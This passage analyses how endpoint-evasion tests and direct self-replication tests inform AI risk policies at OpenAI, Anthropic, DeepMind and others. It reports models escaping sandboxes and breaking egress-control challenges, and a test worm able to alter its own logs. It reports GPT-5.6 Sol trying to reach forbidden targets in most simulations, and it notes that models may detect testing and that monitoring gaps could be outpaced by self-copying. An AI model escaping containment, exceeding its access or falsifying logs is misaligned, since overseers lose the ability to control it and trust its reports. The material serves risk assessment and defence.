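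Endpoint evasion is further from being sufficient or necessary for replication than RepliBench's full set of abilities. It isn't sufficient because a model also needs hardware and weights, and it isn't necessary because a copy on a rented server may never encounter an endpoint product. It is close to necessary, though, for a replicator that takes over protected machines. If a model fails an evasion test, its developer could therefore use the result to rule out that route, but would need other evidence to argue that the model can't replicate on rented servers or unprotected machines.

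### Evasion tests and direct tests of replication

Several teams have tested replication directly instead of using evasion as an indicator. Their experiments leave out most of what the evasion tests cover, and vice versa.

| | Tests of endpoint evasion | Direct tests of replication |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has to produce | A program that works on a protected machine | A working copy of an AI system on another machine |
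| Part of the growth model | Some evidence about *e* | Some evidence about *q* |
| Main omission | Hardware, weights and money | Security tools and responders |
| Length of a run | From under a minute to almost three hours in BypassGym | 30–60 minutes per copy in Palisade's tests, seven days for the worm |
| Main risk of the test | A hostile program that works | An agent that spreads beyond the laboratory |

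Evasion tests are quicker to run and easier to contain than replication tests. Guan and colleagues had to isolate their whole network using the software that ran its virtual machines, where the worm couldn't interfere. They also couldn't rely on the worm's own logs, because it could alter the code that produced them, so they checked each machine independently. Before publishing, they discussed the threat with several Canadian government bodies.

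Direct tests of replication need fewer assumptions because nobody has to infer from another skill that an agent can set up a working copy. Results for OpenAI's models show how different the two kinds of evidence can be. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs and GPT-5.4 produced 12 in 36, leaving out refusals. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released between the two, already scored about as well as GPT-5.4 on Irregular's evasion tasks, with both models near 50%. The ability to copy a model thus improved a great deal over a period in which evasion scores barely changed, and anyone who looked only at those scores would have missed the improvement. However, Palisade's targets had no defences, so the agents had little need for evasion, and this comparison can't rule out a closer connection on protected machines.

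Measuring survival against responders would require a test that combines replication and evasion. UK AISI lists complete replication tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research, and expects the complexity of real systems to make them difficult. A fairly simple version would run the same self-copying agent many times in a contained network, half the time with security tools and responders. If each copy produced an average of two lasting copies without the defences and 0.8 with them, *e* would be 0.8/2, or 0.4. Running the same models through an ordinary evasion test would then show whether their scores predict *e*.

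## How developers and governments use evasion results

When developers decide whether to release a model, they have separate scores for replication and evasion but no test that combines the two. Their published policies specify which findings call for precautions. The policies compared here treat skill at getting past a victim's security software mainly as evidence about attacks by criminals or states. None of them requires precautions against replication because of an endpoint evasion score.

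### How OpenAI separates replication from cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is not a tracked category. It was part of the Model Autonomy category until April 2025, when OpenAI moved it to a list of research categories because it considered the threat models too immature.

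OpenAI now defines ARA as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cybersecurity is a tracked category, so an agent that breaks into servers and hides from their EDR would fall under that category instead of ARA. ARA would cover something closer to an agent that rents its machines and pays for them through fraud.

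This exclusion stops OpenAI from counting one skill twice. But the cybersecurity thresholds concern breaking into systems and attacking at scale, so neither category covers how long copies on stolen servers could keep running.

Before OpenAI widely uses a model rated High for cybersecurity inside the company, it must have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developers' intentions. Cybersecurity is the only category that triggers this requirement, according to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says that a model able to work alone for long periods and bypass the company's sandboxing or monitoring could compromise its ability to manage every other risk. A model's score against commercial EDR products is weak evidence about this loss-of-control risk.

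### The precautionary High rating

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model qualifies as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It can do so by automating complete attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills. It then chose a benchmark for each.

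| Skill | Benchmark | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range | 80% of scenarios passed |
| Consistency, which lets an attacker scale up damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench | 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex |

OpenAI regards excellent results on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for the High capability level, so a model that falls short on any one of them can be ruled out. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass every threshold, so OpenAI applied the High safeguards without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

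The model failed EDR Evasion, the Cyber Range scenario most relevant to stealth. OpenAI evidently set its threshold for the range as a whole, since passing 12 of the 15 scenarios was enough. This is defensible, because a model that finds and exploits vulnerabilities automatically can be rated High without being stealthy. OpenAI's description of consistency also allows for an attacker who is detected but does a great deal of damage.

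The rating thus accounted for avoiding discovery mainly through CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model succeeds at attacking web applications, not whether anyone notices. The two Codex models' scores on it differed by only three points. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the operational consistency required for High. If that judgement rested on CVE-Bench alone, chance could have determined it, although the newer model's much better Cyber Range result also supports its higher rating.

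The rating led OpenAI to train the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, monitor conversations, and require heavy users of its riskier cyber functions to verify their identity. These precautions are mostly against human attackers. The model's capability assessment has no entry for the research category of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), though it includes an update on another research category, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests).

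### The Critical rating

A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level.

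The main evidence came from laboratory tests in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the released version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

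These targets were hardened, but OpenAI's account mentions no monitoring or responders, so the results don't show whether Astra could attack them unnoticed. On Irregular's evasion tests, Astra scored about the same as models OpenAI had rated only High, so evasion can't explain why OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is more relevant to an AI system's first escape. The benchmark's 22 challenges use software similar to some of OpenAI's internal components, such as programs that control outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components alone, so the results do not show that Astra could leave the company's network.

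Under the framework, OpenAI should halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, but it paused only the work that did not meet stricter security rules. It restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

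Those safeguards had to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, so OpenAI also measured how inclined its models were to take such actions. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation that also contained tempting targets. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that passing its alignment tests does not establish that Astra will be reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested.

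### Loss of control in the European code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public document for meeting California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Preparedness Framework* remains OpenAI's foundation for managing the most serious risks, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a set of tiers for loss of control.

OpenAI's tiers use evasion in different senses for cyber offence and loss of control. The middle tier for cyber offence includes stealthy campaigns and enough consistency to avoid discovery, so a BypassGym score would be relevant to it. The middle tier for loss of control concerns a model that can reliably hide from those who test and monitor it. At the top tier, a model can also acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. This nearly describes a replicator, but OpenAI names no test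 or score for it and calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement.

The European code lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks that developers must assess, and it names self-replication as one possible source of loss of control. It does not prescribe an evasion test or a passing score. Developers define their own risk tiers and must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must reduce it or take steps such as restricting or withholding the model. A developer could use evasion results to assess replication risk under the code, but would have to justify the connection between the two.

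### Other developers' policies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind once gave replication more prominence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had an ARA threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a checkpoint based on a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it would prompt further evaluation but would not automatically raise safeguards. The same revision listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation, without a formal threshold.

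Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. By September 2025 the company had dropped that level. It classified cyber attacks as misuse, and its levels for misaligned models concerned whether a model could reason and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. These versions are better evidence of how the company has classified replication than of its present thresholds.

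The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* scores cyber offence and self-replication separately. Each has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. In the laboratory's July 2025 results, some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication, but none crossed it for cyber offence. A policy of inferring replication danger from cyber scores would have missed those models.

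| Policy | Finding that matters | Action it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber High | Thresholds on cyber benchmarks, with expert judgement | Tighter security, misuse safeguards before release, and misalignment safeguards before wide internal use |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Unaided exploits of many hardened systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
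| OpenAI, ARA | No set measurement | Possible promotion to a tracked category |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Software tasks of two to eight hours | More evaluation and preparation of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Early-warning tests for each capability level | A response plan, with a review of safeguards before release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Separate lines for cyber offence and self-replication | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspension |
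| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Further mitigation, restriction or no release if the risk is unacceptable |

### The cost of acting on a weak indicator

A developer that treats a high evasion score as a sign of replication danger may take precautions it does not need. OpenAI's measures in August 2026 show how burdensome such precautions can be, although it took them because of the Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's ability to exploit software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It also says that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

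Safeguards also hinder defenders who have not been vetted. Security staff often build a harmless demonstration of an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations with its standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders.

Misinterpreting evasion results can also lead a developer to spend money on the wrong defence. Improving endpoint detection in response to a high score, for example, does nothing to stop an agent that would rent servers rather than break into them. It is just as risky for a developer to conclude from a low score that checks on cloud accounts can wait.

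### The cost of waiting for direct proof

"Direct proof" could mean a contained experiment in which copies survive against real responders, or an incident. It is reasonable to wait for the experiment if someone is going to run it, but waiting for an incident means relying on defenders to notice the copies in time. OpenAI took 11 days to detect its agents' second round of activity in July 2026.

OpenAI treats ARA as a research category, which has no threshold that requires safeguards, so waiting can become the default. An OpenAI model could improve at copying itself as sharply as the Claude models did in Palisade's tests, and the ARA entry would not in itself require any safeguard. The company tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, it can measure the capability and describe a plausible route to severe harm. These requirements are sensible, and in late 2025 METR also judged rogue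 replication very unlikely.

Whether to take a precaution depends on its cost as well as the evidence. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the model is dangerous. It is worth taking when the probability of danger exceeds *C*/*L*. On the invented figures used earlier for an easy evasion test, a pass raises that probability from 10% to 12%, and a failure lowers it to just under 3%. A pass therefore changes the decision only if *C*/*L* is between 10% and 12%, and a failure only if it is between about 3% and 10%. If the ratio is below 3%, the precaution is worth taking whatever the result. If it is above 12%, justifying the precaution requires stronger evidence than this test can provide.

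Some precautions have enough other uses to count as low-burden. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) recommends training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These steps make escape harder whether or not the escaped model could evade EDR, and they protect outsiders from intrusions like the one at Hugging Face.

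OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Judging by Palisade's tests, an agent could copy itself in that time, so restricting its access to weights and suitable machines in advance matters more than reacting quickly.

### Whether evasion belongs in a replication assessment

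The case for dropping evasion from replication assessments is that developers already count it under cyber offence, so counting it again adds little information. Readers could also mistake flat evasion scores for a flat replication risk, even while models are getting much better at installing copies of themselves.

The case for keeping evasion tests is that tests of copying usually leave out defences. Without evasion tests, an agent could look ready to spread even though ordinary security software would stop it. Keeping them adds little extra work, because developers already run them to assess misuse. OpenAI's governance document includes a sensible rule for such results: some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but passing them does not establish that an agent has it.

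Evasion results are better used as one piece of evidence, and only when assessing whether an agent could spread across protected machines. If an agent passes, the developer should run a harder test with responders before taking expensive action.
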